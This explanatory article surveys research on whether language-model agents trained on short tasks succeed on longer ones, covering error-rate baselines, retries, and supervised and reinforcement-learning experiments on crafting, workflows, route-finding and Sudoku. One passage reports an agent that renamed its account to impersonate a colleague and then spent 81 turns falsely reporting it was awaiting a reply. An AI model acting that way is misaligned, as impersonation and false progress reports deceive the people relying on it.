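# How language-model agents perform on tasks longer than those they were trained on

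## What it means to test an agent beyond its training length

A language-model agent is a program that uses a large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots, to carry out a task one action at a time. It might search the web, edit files, run commands or move pieces in a puzzle. Developers train these agents on tasks of limited length, and people use them for jobs that need many more steps. Length extrapolation means success on tasks longer than any in the agent's training.

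Measuring performance beyond the training length takes some care because a longer task has more chances to go wrong, so success rates fall with length even if the agent's skill stays the same. Longer tasks also tend to have harder steps and more text to read.

### The agent and its training

An agent works in a loop. The model receives an observation, which is text describing the current situation, such as a web page or an error message, and replies with an action, also in text. Software around the model, called the harness, carries out the action and returns the result as the next observation. *The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,547 papers on long tasks, uses "agent" to mean only the model and its prompting. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) includes the harness. The second definition suits measurements of task length better, because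 the same model completes longer tasks in a better harness, so a success rate always describes the model and harness together.

At each step, a model can use only the text that fits in its context window, the largest amount it can read at once. This is measured in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The simplest harness keeps the whole history of the run in the window, so the text grows with every step. In *From Reasoning to Agentic*, a survey of reinforcement learning for language models, Zhang (2026) puts agent runs at 10 to more than 100 turns and 100,000 to 500,000 tokens or more. Other harnesses summarise or discard older material, so a task with many steps can run in a fairly small window. The number of steps and the amount of text are therefore separate, though Chen and colleagues find that the literature often treats them as the same.

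In supervised fine-tuning, developers adjust a model's weights to make the correct outputs in a set of examples more probable. For an agent, each example pairs a situation with the action that a person, a program or a stronger model took in it. Training minimises the sum of −log P(correct action | situation) over all the examples. Nie, Lan and colleagues (2026), in *State Representation Shapes Long-Horizon Agent Learning and Transfer*, used 800 such examples to teach small models to process tables with software tools. Every example started from a correct history. At test time, the agent has to act on its own history, which may contain mistakes that were not in any training example.

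In reinforcement learning, the agent attempts the task itself. A checker scores the outcome, and the training algorithm makes actions from high-scoring runs more likely and those from low-scoring runs less likely. For agents, the score, or reward, is usually a single number given at the end of the run, such as 1 for a solved puzzle and 0 otherwise.

### Why extrapolation would be useful

Training on long tasks is difficult because the runs take a long time and the tasks are scarce. In *KLong*, Liu, Ma and colleagues (2026) trained an agent to reproduce the results of machine-learning papers, which can take it more than 12 hours. They judged reinforcement learning on complete runs infeasible, so they cut the runs off at time limits that they raised in stages. *Tev* (2026), a paper from Adobe Research and the University of California, Los Angeles, says that long, complex tasks are hard to write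 and check, whereas *h1* describes data for short tasks as abundant.

The final reward also becomes less informative as runs get longer. Suppose an agent makes a wrong tool call at its third turn, then takes dozens of correct actions but still fails. As Zhang points out, the simplest algorithms penalise the wrong call and the correct actions equally. This is the credit-assignment problem of working out which actions helped or hurt from a single reward at the end. *Milestone-Guided Policy Learning for Long-Horizon Language Agents* adds that successes become so scarce on long tasks that almost no learning signal remains. Some runs never reach a reward. *LexiHorizon* (2026) notes that in web search, where tool outputs pile up in the context window, a run can exhaust its text budget before the agent answers.

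In *On Training Large Language Models for Long-Horizon Tasks*, Kim, Cho and colleagues (2026) found that longer tasks made training unstable even when the individual steps were no harder. They built tasks with identical decision rules that differed only in the number of actions required. Developers could avoid a good part of this instability if skill learned on short tasks carried over to long ones, which they call horizon generalization.

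### Task length, run length and the step cap

"Long-horizon" has no standard meaning. Benchmarks measure horizon by tool calls, reasoning steps or elapsed time, often with no stated reason, a practice that *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* (2026) criticizes. Questions about extrapolation require distinguishing task length from run length. Task length is the smallest number of steps that a task requires, and run length is the number of steps that an agent takes, including retries and detours.

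Suppose a job consists of twenty edits to a table, in a fixed order. An agent that gets each edit right the first time finishes in twenty steps, while one that makes three failed calls for every successful one takes eighty. The second run is four times as long, but the task length is still twenty. Wang and colleagues use the same two figures to make the point that the observed length of a run often reflects error.

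They also describe a real case in which an agent in a simulated software company had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, for the location of a code repository, copy the repository and start a server. The agent renamed its own account "Alex Turner", sent the question to somebody else, and then spent 81 turns reporting that it was still waiting for a reply. The run lasted 98 actions, and the agent copied nothing. Anyone who sorted runs by observed length would count this one as evidence that agents fail at long tasks, but the run was long because the agent failed.

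The number of steps a task requires and the number of turns an agent takes can also diverge during training. *Agentic ESOpt* (2026) compares two training methods on Sudoku puzzles whose shortest solutions take 15 steps. The agent trained with a version of GRPO, a widely used algorithm, took more and more surplus turns as training went on, while the agent trained with the other method stayed close to the shortest solution. Both agents had the same training length measured in required steps, but they took quite different numbers of turns. An agent that wasted many turns in training may therefore have already experienced runs with as many turns as a longer task takes.

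A step cap is the most steps an agent may take in one run, and researchers can set it separately for training and testing. An agent that needs 80 calls to make 20 edits passes under a cap of 100 and fails under a cap of 40, so a success rate depends on both the task length and the cap. If researchers lengthen the tasks but keep the cap at 32, a task of 8 steps leaves room for 24 wasted calls, one of 16 steps leaves room for 16, and one of 32 steps leaves none. Success would then fall for a reason that has little to do with extrapolation. Nie and colleagues avoid this by defining task length as the number of required operations and capping total calls, including failed ones, at twice that number.

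### Three tests that go by the same name

The most direct test is to train an agent on tasks of one length and test it on tasks that require more steps. Nie and colleagues trained on workflows of four operations and tested on workflows of eight or sixteen. They could do this because they had generated the tasks themselves and knew both lengths. Men, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *The Physics of Multi-Turn Long-Horizon Planning*, also controlled what the model saw in its first training phase, arguing that nobody can trace the source of an ability in a model that has learned from opaque Internet data.

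Other researchers keep the same kind of task but let the agent take more actions. An agent limited to ten actions in training might be allowed thirty at test time, though it need not use the extra ones. If it does better, the gain comes from looking around more, checking its work or trying again, which is usually called interaction scaling. An agent could benefit from a higher limit and still be unable to complete a task that requires thirty correct actions in order.

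The best-known measurements of how released models perform on tasks of different lengths come from the research organisation METR. Its *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) defines a task's length as the time a human needs to complete it, and reports each model's 50% horizon, the length at which its success rate falls to one half. These results show how success varies with length, but they do not measure extrapolation, because outsiders usually do not know how long a model's training tasks were and so cannot tell which test tasks are longer.

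Curves of success rate against task length are also a poor guide to how the failure rate changes during a run. Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, first interpreted METR's data as fitting a constant failure rate, but in 2026 concluded that the rate declines as a task goes on. Zhao (2026) then proved in *Within-task hazards of AI agents* that a curve of the usual shape can arise even if the failure rate rises within each task, because tasks of equal length differ in difficulty.

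### Scoring single steps and whole tasks

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun et al., 2025) defines two of the standard measures. Step accuracy is the share of steps done correctly, whether or not the earlier steps were correct. Task accuracy is the share of tasks with no mistakes up to a given step.

A running sum shows the difference between step accuracy and task accuracy. Suppose the total is 40, the next number is 7, and the model writes 48, which is wrong. The next number is 5, and the model writes 53. This second step counts as correct under step accuracy because 48 plus 5 is 53, even though the total should be 52. Under task accuracy, the whole attempt counts as failed once the model makes its first error.

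Task accuracy is also stricter than the success rate that most papers report. If an agent makes a wrong move, undoes it and finishes the task, the run counts toward the success rate but not toward task accuracy.

In a free run, the agent continues from the results of its own earlier actions, as it always does in real use. A mistake late in a free run is hard to explain because it could come from the distance from the start, the amount of text in the context window, or the agent's own earlier mistakes in that text. Measuring correct-prefix accuracy rules out the last of these causes. Before each step, the evaluator restores a correct history up to that point, then asks for one action and scores it, so a wrong answer at step 6 cannot affect step 7. Nie and colleagues, who call this measure oracle-prefix accuracy, warn against reading it as a success rate, because the agent never has to complete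 a task by building on its own actions.

The measure can also mark good moves as wrong when a task allows several, because evaluators often compare each action with a single reference answer. Nie and colleagues checked the mismatches on branching workflows and found that 65 were legal actions that moved the task forward. This problem does not arise on a simple chain of operations, where only one unfinished step is possible at any time.

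### The constant-error baseline

We need two assumptions to calculate how fast success should fall as tasks get longer if the agent's skill stays the same. The first is that every step has the same chance p of being correct, independently of the other steps. The second is that no error gets repaired, so one mistake fails the task.

A task of n steps then succeeds only if all n steps are correct, and the probabilities multiply:

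success over n steps = p × p × … × p = p^n

To find the length at which success has fallen to some level s, set p^n = s and take logarithms of both sides. This gives n × ln(p) = ln(s), and so

n = ln(s) / ln(p)

which one rounds up to a whole step. Sinha and colleagues derive the formula in this way, with assumptions like those that the computer scientist Yann LeCun used in 2023. For the 50% horizon, s is 0.5 and the formula becomes −0.693 / ln(p). When p is close to 1, that is roughly 0.69 divided by the error rate.

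| Step accuracy p | Success at 10 steps | Success at 100 steps | 50% horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 35% | under 0.01% | about 7 steps |
| 0.99 | 90% | 37% | about 69 steps |
| 0.999 | 99% | 90% | about 693 steps |

Each tenfold cut in the per-step error rate lengthens the horizon about tenfold. Raising per-step accuracy from 99% to 99.9% would look negligible on a test of single steps, but it turns an agent that usually fails at 100-step tasks into one that usually succeeds.

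Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, applied the same idea to METR's data, measuring task length in minutes of human working time instead of steps. If the failure rate is constant, each agent has a half-life, like a radioactive isotope, and doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success. The 80% horizon should then be 0.32 times the 50% horizon, or about a third as long. METR measured 80% horizons that were only a sixth to a quarter as long as the 50% horizons. Ord offered the model as a baseline for measuring deviations, and that is its best use, since a baseline is useful even if errors aren't really constant and independent.

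An agent's success rate can fall on longer tasks even when its skill carries over in full. Suppose an agent trained on tasks of up to 10 steps and gets 99% of steps right, with the same accuracy at step 95 as at step 5. It succeeds on 90% of 10-step tasks and 37% of 100-step tasks. Reported on its own, this 53-point drop could be mistaken for a failure to extrapolate.

Now suppose that it had succeeded on only 5% of the 100-step tasks. If the first ten steps go as before, the other ninety must be going wrong about 3.2% of the time each, more than three times the earlier rate. Here something has changed beyond the training length. A falling success rate cannot settle the matter by itself, and the test is whether step accuracy falls too. (In the running-sum experiments of Sinha and colleagues, it did.)

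A rough version of this check estimates the per-step success rate by taking the n-th root of the success rate on tasks of n steps. The 10th root of 0.90 and the 100th root of 0.37 are both about 0.99. This works only if the tasks at each length are about equally hard, because with a mixture of easy and hard tasks the roots can differ even when the per-step success rate on each task stays the same. Scoring the steps directly is better, and it also gets more data from a small experiment. Twenty tasks of 100 steps yield only twenty passes or failures but up to two thousand scored steps, although the steps within one run are not independent.

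### What retries and repair do to the baseline

The assumption that no error gets repaired is often false. Many tools reject a bad call with an error message and change nothing, so the agent can try again. If each step allows one retry, and the retry has the same chance of being right as the first attempt, a step fails only when both attempts fail. Its effective accuracy is then 1 − (1 − p)². For an agent with p = 0.9, effective accuracy is 0.99, and the 50% horizon rises from about 7 steps to about 69.

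Nie and colleagues tested a 27-billion-parameter model, without training it on their workflows, on twenty tasks of sixteen operations each. Its correct-prefix accuracy over steps 5 to 16 was 82%. At that accuracy, all twelve steps would be correct about 9% of the time, so the baseline predicts at most about two completed tasks, but the model completed sixteen of the twenty. Every run contained at least one rejected call, and the average run took 22.8 calls for the sixteen operations, under the cap of 32.

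The results fell between the predictions for no retries and for independent retries, and were much closer to the latter. If each attempt had succeeded independently with probability 82%, the average run would have taken about 19 calls and almost none would have hit the cap, but four of the twenty tasks remained unfinished. Presumably some steps were much harder than others, or the agent tended to repeat a wrong choice after the error message.

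These forgiving conditions depend on the environment as much as on the agent. In these workflows, a rejected call uses one step and corrupts nothing. In other environments a wrong action may be accepted, and the agent then has to find the error before it can undo it. Wang and colleagues had a language model annotate 95 failed runs by teams of agents. In 72% of the runs, the record contained evidence contradicting the mistake before the run failed, and in 88% of those cases no agent acted on it. The sample includes only failed runs, so these figures don't measure how often agents repair their errors.

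Retries can also hide a loss of skill. Suppose an agent's step accuracy drops from 99% to 95% once it passes its training length. Over 100 steps with no retries, the drop lowers the success rate from 37% to under 1%, which is obvious. With one independent retry per step, the same drop lowers it from 99% to 78%, which a reader could mistake for the decline expected on a longer task. The extra errors would still make the run longer, which is a good reason to report the number of steps taken alongside the share of tasks completed.

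## Supervised training on short tasks, tested on longer ones

Supervised training allows the cleanest tests of length extrapolation, because researchers control every training example and know exactly how long the training tasks were. Three studies from 2026 trained small models on short, program-generated tasks, then tested them on longer tasks of the same kind. In all three, success on the longer tasks fell below the constant-error baseline, and in most tests far below it. Two of the studies also found that training on a small number of longer examples recovered much of the loss.

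### Three tasks with known training lengths

Men and colleagues built a crafting game in which the agent starts with a set of items and has to make a target item by combining them, one combination per turn. To make a Star Elixir, for example, it needs a Ruby Matrix and a Unicorn Matrix. A Ruby Matrix takes a Nymph Gel and a Quartz Solution, and a Nymph Gel takes a Mithril Nugget and a Sylph Thread. The starting set also contains a few useless items. The prompt lists the items and their categories but leaves out the recipes, which the model has to learn in training. The game has three settings (alchemy, farming and electronics), each with 200 item categories on five levels. Task length is the number of combinations in the solution, which the program that generates the task computes exactly.

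The model has 100 million parameters and was trained from random weights only on solutions to these tasks. Men and colleagues sorted the tasks into a short band of 1 to 5 steps, a middle band of 6 to 8, and a long band of 9 or more (9 to 12 in the test set). They tested 480 tasks in each band, with eight attempts at each task and a limit of 20 steps. The test tasks used the same recipes as the training tasks but new combinations of items. The task counts imply that the short band includes a one-step task for every item that can be made, so training only on short tasks still covers every recipe.

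In the table-processing workflows of Nie and colleagues, each operation takes the table produced by the previous one and changes the numbers in a column, sorts the rows, filters the rows or selects columns. At every step, the prompt shows all the tables made so far and two candidate operations with their settings. One is the correct next operation and the other comes from elsewhere in the same workflow. The agent doesn't have to remember any recipes. It picks an operation and writes out the call, and a tool does the computation. Longer workflows repeat the same four kinds of operation, so step 12 requires no skills beyond those needed at step 4. The main test used Qwen3-1.7B, a general-purpose model with 1.7 billion parameters, and training changed only a small set of added weights called an adapter.

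Tong, Ye and colleagues (2026) used route-finding on grid maps with some connections blocked in *Generalization in LLM Problem Solving*. The model receives the names of a start point and an end point and writes the whole route as a string of compass moves. A route counts as correct only if no shorter one exists. The model is not an agent in the usual sense, because it gets no observations between moves and cannot correct a mistake. The task is useful because any long optimal route can be split into two segments, each the shortest route between its own endpoints, and the researchers can test the model on each segment separately.

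They trained a small eight-layer model in two stages. The first stage used ten million random walks over all the maps, including those reserved for testing. After this stage, every route the model produced was legal but none was the shortest. The second stage used shortest paths of at most 20 moves, all from a single map of 2,000 points. The random walks were much longer than these paths, so the model had already been trained extensively to produce long sequences of moves before the test.

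### Success beyond the training length

After training only on short tasks, the crafting model solved 93.12% of short tasks at least once in eight attempts. It solved 0.83% of the middle tasks and none of the long ones. The table gives a stricter measure, the share of all attempts that succeeded, for several mixtures of training data.

| Training data | Short tasks (1–5 steps) | Middle tasks (6–8) | Long tasks (9 or more) |
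|---|---|---|---|
| All short tasks | 89.84% | 0.39% | 0% |
| Plus 5% of the middle tasks | 92.50% | 45.13% | 0.78% |
| Plus 50% of the middle tasks | 91.28% | 48.65% | 0.83% |
| Plus all the middle tasks | 97.97% | 87.66% | 1.74% |
| Plus all the middle and 50% of the long tasks | 98.20% | 88.07% | 74.84% |

Success collapsed on tasks just longer than the longest in training. A model trained on tasks of up to five steps failed at six to eight, while one trained on up to eight steps did well at those lengths but failed from nine onward. The step cap probably didn't cause this, since even a 12-step task leaves eight spare turns.

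The workflow agent's success rate also fell quickly as workflows got longer. After training on workflows of four operations, it completed 20 out of 20 new workflows of that length, 5 out of 20 with eight operations and none out of 20 with sixteen. Separate adapters, each trained and tested on one of these lengths, completed 20, 20 and 17 respectively. Before training on workflows, the model had completed two of the four-operation workflows and none of the longer ones. So a model of this size can learn to complete sixteen operations in a row, but training on four-operation examples was not enough to teach it to do so.

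Nie and colleagues trained each adapter on 800 actions, taken from 200 workflows of four operations, 100 of eight or 50 of sixteen. The four-operation adapter failed despite training on four times as many workflows as the sixteen-operation adapter, which succeeded. The sixteen-operation adapter's prompts were longer, however, and contained more text in total.

The samples are small. With 20 tasks, an observed rate of 25% is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 11% to 47%. All five training runs produced a perfect score at four operations, but Nie and colleagues tested only one of the resulting adapters on longer workflows. Results also varied between the three runs trained at sixteen operations, which completed 45, 49 and 35 of 50 workflows. Nie and colleagues also trained models with 8 and 27 billion parameters, but tested them only at the lengths used in training, so these results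 don't show whether a larger model would have extrapolated.

In the route-finding study, success fell more gradually. The model solved more than 90% of problems on unfamiliar maps when the paths were no longer than those in training, 77.4% when they were 21 to 30 moves long, and 53.0% when they were 31 to 40. The decline was nearly the same on the training map as on new ones. The model must have learned a general method, since it found shortest routes on maps where it had never seen one, but the method became unreliable on longer paths. Good performance on new tasks is therefore poor evidence of good performance on longer ones.

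### How far the results fall below the baseline

The crafting model succeeded on 89.84% of tasks averaging about three steps, which implies a per-step accuracy of about 0.965 (the cube root of 0.8984). Over seven steps, a typical length for the middle band, the constant-error baseline is 0.965⁷, or about 78%. The observed success rate was 0.39%. The estimate is rough because the short band mixes tasks of different lengths, but no reasonable correction could close a gap of that size. For the model trained on both the short and middle bands, the same calculation gives about 83% at ten steps, compared with an observed rate of 1.74%.

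The workflow agent's twenty runs at four operations were all perfect, so they cannot be used to estimate an error rate. In a second test, Nie and colleagues used the first four, eight and sixteen operations of the same twenty workflows, so the early steps were identical at every length. Correct-prefix accuracy over the first four steps was 79 out of 80, or 98.75%. At that rate, the agent would complete 90% of the eight-operation workflows and 82% of the sixteen-operation workflows without retries, but it completed 40% and 0%.

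Tong and colleagues split each long path into two parts, each within the training length, and asked the route-finding model to solve the parts as separate problems. If longer paths were harder only because they allow more mistakes, the model would solve the whole path about as often as it solved both parts. This comparison doesn't require an estimate of the model's accuracy on each step.

| Study | Longest training task | Length of test tasks | Constant-error baseline | Observed success |
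|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men and colleagues | 5 | 6–8 | 78% | 0.4% |
| Men and colleagues | 8 | 9–12 | 83% | 1.7% |
| Nie and colleagues | 4 | 8 | 90% | 40% |
| Nie and colleagues | 4 | 16 | 82% | 0% |
| Tong and colleagues | 20 | 21–30 | 85% | 77% |
| Tong and colleagues | 20 | 31–40 | 80% | 53% |

The route-finding results are the closest to the baseline, perhaps because that model had already learned from the random walks to keep writing legal moves over long distances. The crafting model had never been given anything longer than its training tasks. This explanation is only a guess, since the two studies differ in many other ways.

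### Recursive instability

Tong and colleagues use the term "recursive instability" for a model's failure on a long problem when it can solve each of the parts. They contrast it with what they call hardness accumulation, in which a long path fails because it is more likely to contain a part that the model cannot solve. To separate the two, they split the success rate on long paths into two terms:

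P(whole) = P(whole, given both parts solved) × P(both parts solved) + P(whole solved, but not both parts)

The middle factor, P(both parts solved), measures hardness accumulation. It fell modestly, from 84.6% for paths of 21 to 30 moves to 79.6% for paths of 31 to 40. The first factor, which measures how well the model does on the whole path when it can solve both parts, fell from 81.1% to 58.9%. The last term was small in both groups, at 8.2% and 6.1%. It follows that in each group, the model had solved both parts separately in about 70% of the cases where it failed the whole path.

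This rules out difficult stretches of map as the main cause, but it doesn't show what the instability consists of. "Recursive" implies that the model becomes less reliable as it applies a rule repeatedly. The measurement doesn't establish that, because cutting a path in two also gives each part a nearer destination. A model that had only learned to head for destinations up to 20 moves away might go wrong on its first move towards one 35 moves away, and this would produce the same numbers.

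Another of their experiments gives some support to this alternative. They trained a small classifier to predict the remaining distance to the destination from the model's internal activations, and it picked the correct one of ten distance ranges up to 86% of the time, even on a new map. So the model seems to keep track of the remaining distance. The ranges only covered distances of 1 to 20, so the experiment doesn't show what happens to this signal when the destination is farther away.

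The kinds of error also changed with length. On paths of 10 to 20 moves, 80% of the failures were legal routes that reached the destination but were not the shortest, and the other 20% never reached it. On paths of 40 to 50 moves, 49% of the failures never reached the destination, 45% were too long and 6% contained an illegal move. The model's moves were still mostly legal, but it had trouble choosing those that led to the destination. Scores were higher when any legal route to the destination counted as a success, but they still declined with length.

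### The step at which accuracy falls

Correct-prefix accuracy can show where an agent starts to go wrong. For the adapter trained on four operations, Nie and colleagues measured 68.8% over steps 5 to 8 of the eight-operation workflows and 50.4% over steps 5 to 16 of the sixteen-operation workflows. The prompt offers two candidate operations, so an agent that chose at random and always wrote a valid call would score 50%.

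In the second test, which scored the sixteen-operation workflows in blocks of four steps, the decline began right after the training length:

| Steps | Correct choices | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 1–4 | 79 of 80 | 99% |
| 5–8 | 60 of 80 | 75% |
| 9–12 | 49 of 80 | 61% |
| 13–16 | 42 of 80 | 53% |

From step 5 onward, the prompt shows more tables than it did in any training example. At every step, the correct operation is the one whose input table exists and whose output table does not. But the model, trained on only four operations, may have learned a cruder rule that works only when there are few tables. Consistent with this, the same adapter completed far more of the long workflows when the researchers hid the contents of most tables, although their method of hiding them also revealed which input mattered.

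The measured step accuracies explain the workflow completion rates fairly well, assuming that retries achieved nothing. At 68.8% accuracy per step, the chance of four correct steps in a row is 0.688⁴, or about 22%, and the agent completed 25% of the eight-operation workflows. At 50.4%, twelve correct steps in a row would almost never happen, and the agent completed none of the sixteen-operation workflows.

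However, the agent could retry after a rejected call, within the step cap. If each retry had been an independent attempt with the same accuracy, nearly all of the eight-operation workflows and more than four in five of the sixteen-operation ones would have succeeded. The errors must therefore have persisted, with the agent repeating its wrong choice or making another after seeing the error message. The researchers always took the model's most probable output, so a retry could differ from the first attempt only because the prompt now included the error message and showed fewer calls remaining. The untrained 27-billion-parameter model recovered from most of its rejected calls under the same settings, so these settings don't always make errors persist.

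Men and colleagues scored the crafting model on whole tasks, so there is no comparable breakdown of its errors. Given how the task works, errors could start on the first turn. Before each action, the model writes a chain of reasoning that starts at the target and works down through the missing ingredients to something it can make immediately. In a longer task, this chain will often pass through more missing ingredients. The workflow agent never has to plan ahead in this way, and its first four steps were as good on a sixteen-operation workflow as on a four-operation one.

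### How much longer training data is needed

Adding 5% of the middle-band tasks to the crafting model's training data raised the share of middle tasks that it solved at least once in eight attempts from 0.83% to 51.88%. The total number of training updates stayed the same. Going by the published task counts, the model trained on about 2,000 middle tasks alongside roughly 300,000 short ones, and the middle tasks made up 2% of all the training actions. The short tasks had evidently taught the model nearly everything it needed, and relatively few longer examples were enough for it to use that knowledge.

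The benefit extended little to the long tasks. With the same 5% of middle tasks in training, the model solved 1.25% of the long tasks at least once, and with all the middle tasks it solved 2.71%. Adding 5% of the long tasks (about 850) to the full short and middle data raised this to 11.46%.

That last figure, 11.46%, may understate what 850 long tasks can do. The same run also did badly on the middle band, where its average success was 41.59%, compared with 87.66% for the run with no long tasks and 88.07% for the run with half of them. It is hard to see why a few long examples would hurt performance on middle tasks when many more do not. More likely, results vary a good deal between training runs, and this one scored unusually low. Each row of the experiment appears to rest on one training run, so only the very large differences are safe to interpret.

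Tong and colleagues found much the same with paths. They trained on paths of up to 20 moves and tried to improve success on paths of exactly 30. Adding paths of 32 and 34 moves, about 1% of the training data, raised success to nearly 90%. Adding paths of 22 and 24 moves helped only slightly, even at 12% of the data. Adding paths of 80 moves made the results worse.

In both studies, the training examples had to be at least as long as the test tasks to help much. A 30-move path no longer tests length extrapolation once the training data contains 32-move paths, so these experiments don't show how to make models extrapolate. They do show that extending the training length can take little effort when someone can produce correct long examples, which was easy here because a program generated both the tasks and the solutions.

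### Written reasoning, flawed examples and coverage

Other features of the training data had large effects, but mostly on how well these models learned tasks of the lengths they trained on.

Written state tracking was one thing that helped. Men and colleagues compared the crafting model that writes out its reasoning with one that names its next combination directly. The reasoning version states the goal, recalls the recipe, checks which ingredients are present and works down to a combination it can make. Its replies averaged about 220 tokens, compared with 30 for direct answers. The direct version learned faster at first, but its peak performance was lower. Writing out the state raised average success on short tasks from 89.5% to 98.9%, on middle-length tasks by 39.3 percentage points and on long tasks by 45.8 points.

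Men and colleagues describe this as stronger generalization to long tasks. However, both versions had trained on all three bands, so they were generalizing to new combinations of items at familiar lengths. The model trained only on short tasks also wrote out its reasoning, but still failed nearly every middle-length task. State tracking helped the model learn long tasks from long examples, but the model still needed those examples.

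Flawed training examples reduced success most on long tasks. Men and colleagues wrote the training data in several formats, keeping the total amount of data constant. Some formats had correct actions and others had flawed ones, in which the reply skips the reasoning and picks items that do not combine into anything useful. With only correct formats, success averaged 79% across short, middle and long tasks. With equal numbers of correct and flawed formats, it averaged 26% (68% on short tasks, 9% on middle tasks and 1% on long ones). With twice as many flawed formats as correct ones, it averaged 15%, nearly all of it from short tasks. Adding more varieties of correct format made little difference.

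They attribute the collapse to errors that accumulate over a run, but accumulation at a constant rate explains only part of it. A 68% success rate over about three steps implies 88% accuracy per step, which would still give about 41% success over seven steps, well above the observed 9%. Errors must therefore have been more frequent or harder to undo on the longer tasks, even though this model was trained on examples of every length.

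In the route-finding study, Tong and colleagues varied the coverage and diversity of the training problems. Coverage is the share of points on the training map that appear in at least one training problem, and diversity is the average number of different destinations paired with each starting point. When training covered only 4% of the points, raising diversity from its lowest to its highest setting increased success on new maps from 8% to 29%. At 32% coverage, the same change increased success from 47% to 91%. Once coverage was high, increasing it further helped little. With a fixed and fairly small amount of data, training on many problems with one solution each gave 94% success, compared with 82% for fewer problems with 32 solutions each.

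A small check on mathematics word problems, using a model with 7 billion parameters, gave a similar result. In one category, accuracy was 70% before training. It rose to 82% with broad coverage of problem types, to 74% when the same amount of data covered fewer types in more depth, and to 72% with ten solutions per problem. This check did not involve longer problems.

Tong and colleagues tested the best model at each of several data sizes, and success always fell once the paths exceeded the training length. Better coverage of the map taught the model to find short routes in more places, but it learned to find longer routes only from longer examples.

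### More attempts and reinforcement learning

A model may be able to solve a problem and still fail on its first attempt. To test this, Tong and colleagues sampled ten routes for each problem and selected either the most frequent or the shortest. Choosing the shortest is generous, because it uses the goal of the task to make the selection. Both the supervised model and one trained with reinforcement learning improved with this extra computation, but success still declined with length in much the same way.

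The results for the crafting model also suggest that repeated attempts have limited value on tasks longer than those in training. After training on short tasks alone, the model succeeded in 0.39% of single attempts on the middle band. If every task had that chance of success, eight independent attempts per task would solve about 3% of the tasks at least once, but the model solved only 0.83%. The successes came from a few tasks that it could solve repeatedly.

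For the reinforcement learning test, Tong and colleagues took a supervised model after one pass through the training data and trained it with reinforcement learning for up to 20 more passes over the same problems. The model wrote eight routes for each problem, with a reward of 1 for a shortest path and 0 for anything else. For comparison, they also extended supervised training, which improved the results on longer paths at first, then made them much worse as the model fitted its examples too closely. The results with reinforcement learning stayed stable but were never better than those of the best supervised model. The two methods also led to almost the same mix of errors. On paths of 40 to 50 moves, 50% of the failed routes after reinforcement learning never reached the destination, compared with 49% after supervised training.

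The reinforcement-learned model also gained less from repeated attempts. Even the shortest of ten routes it generated only matched the supervised model's single best guess. Tong and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning had narrowed the range of routes the model generates.

They give a reason not to generalize too far from this comparison. Reinforcement learning should have the greatest advantage when a good solution is hard to produce but easy to check. Here, a program can compute a shortest path almost as easily as it can check one, so the supervised model had perfect examples to imitate and reinforcement learning had little to add. Results could differ on tasks where good examples are noisy or scarce.

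## Reinforcement learning on short tasks, tested on longer ones

In the main study on this topic, by Kim and colleagues, agents trained by reinforcement learning on short tasks could often complete longer ones with no further training. A second study, *h1*, found some carry-over from short chains of arithmetic problems to slightly longer ones. Reinforcement learning might help because the agent practises on its own runs, mistakes included, rather than only copying correct examples. But it is much less clear that reinforcement learning explains these results, because the tasks also differ from those in the supervised studies in ways that make extrapolation easier.

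### Changing the number of moves but not the rules

Kim and colleagues built three tasks to vary length alone: Sudoku, web navigation and Rush Hour, a sliding puzzle in which the player moves vehicles around a small grid until one car can get out. According to labindex's *horizon length*, an entry in an online index of AI research, the main model was Qwen3-1.7B and the Sudoku boards were all 9×9, with varying numbers of empty cells.

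Sudoku suits this design. If the agent fills one cell per turn, a board with 15 empty cells has a task length of 15. Each puzzle has a single solution, so a program can score every move. Kim and colleagues count a move as correct when it puts the right digit in an empty cell, and the agent may fill the cells in any order.

The rules of Sudoku are the same on every board, but they can be harder to apply when more cells are empty. The easiest move is to complete a row that has only one gap. If the gaps fall at random, a given empty cell has about a 65% chance of being the only gap in its row when the board has 5 empty cells. The chance is about 20% with 15 empty cells and below 1% with 40. *Agentic ESOpt* acknowledges this problem in its own Sudoku tasks, where boards with more empty cells also give the agent less information. Counting empty cells is therefore not enough to hold the reasoning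 constant, which Kim and colleagues set out to do.

### Why longer tasks destabilise training

Kim and colleagues say training becomes unstable on longer tasks because successful runs become too rare to learn from (the exploration problem) and credit assignment gets harder.

*Agentic ESOpt* trained separate agents on Sudoku boards with 5, 10 and 15 empty cells. Agents received a reward of 1 for a complete solution and 0 for anything else, and had at most three turns per empty cell. Each agent trained on 32 puzzles of one length and was tested on 32 new puzzles of the same length, so the results measure how hard each length is to learn but don't measure extrapolation to longer puzzles.

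| Agent | 5 empty cells | 10 empty cells | 15 empty cells |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4-billion-parameter model, untrained | 63.5% | 31.3% | 10.4% |
| Same model after PPO | 90.6% | 56.3% | 0% |
| Same model after GRPO (better of two settings) | 85.4% | 67.7% | 40.6% |
| Same model after evolution strategies | 89.6% | 62.5% | 53.1% |
| 27-billion-parameter model, untrained | 86.5% | 50.0% | 28.1% |

The exploration problem follows from how GRPO uses rewards. The agent attempts each puzzle eight times, and the algorithm compares each attempt with the group:

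advantage = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation

Training makes actions from runs with a positive advantage more likely. If all eight attempts fail, every reward equals the average, so every advantage is zero and the agent learns nothing from the reward. Assuming puzzles of the same length are equally hard, the untrained 4-billion-parameter model's success rates imply that all eight attempts would fail on about 5% of the 10-cell puzzles and 41% of the 15-cell ones. With the same accuracy per cell as on 15-cell puzzles, the model would succeed in about 1% of attempts at 30-cell puzzles, and all eight attempts would fail on 92% of them.

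The credit-assignment problem shows up in the formula for the update. In its simplest form, the estimated direction in which to change the weights is

g = (R − b) × [∇log π(a₁|s₁) + … + ∇log π(a_H|s_H)]

Here R is the outcome of the run, b is a typical outcome, and each term in the brackets is the change in weights that would make one action more likely in the situation where the agent took it. R − b multiplies all H terms, whether or not the actions affected the outcome. If the outcome depends only weakly on any single action and the terms are roughly uncorrelated, the variance of the estimate grows in proportion to H.

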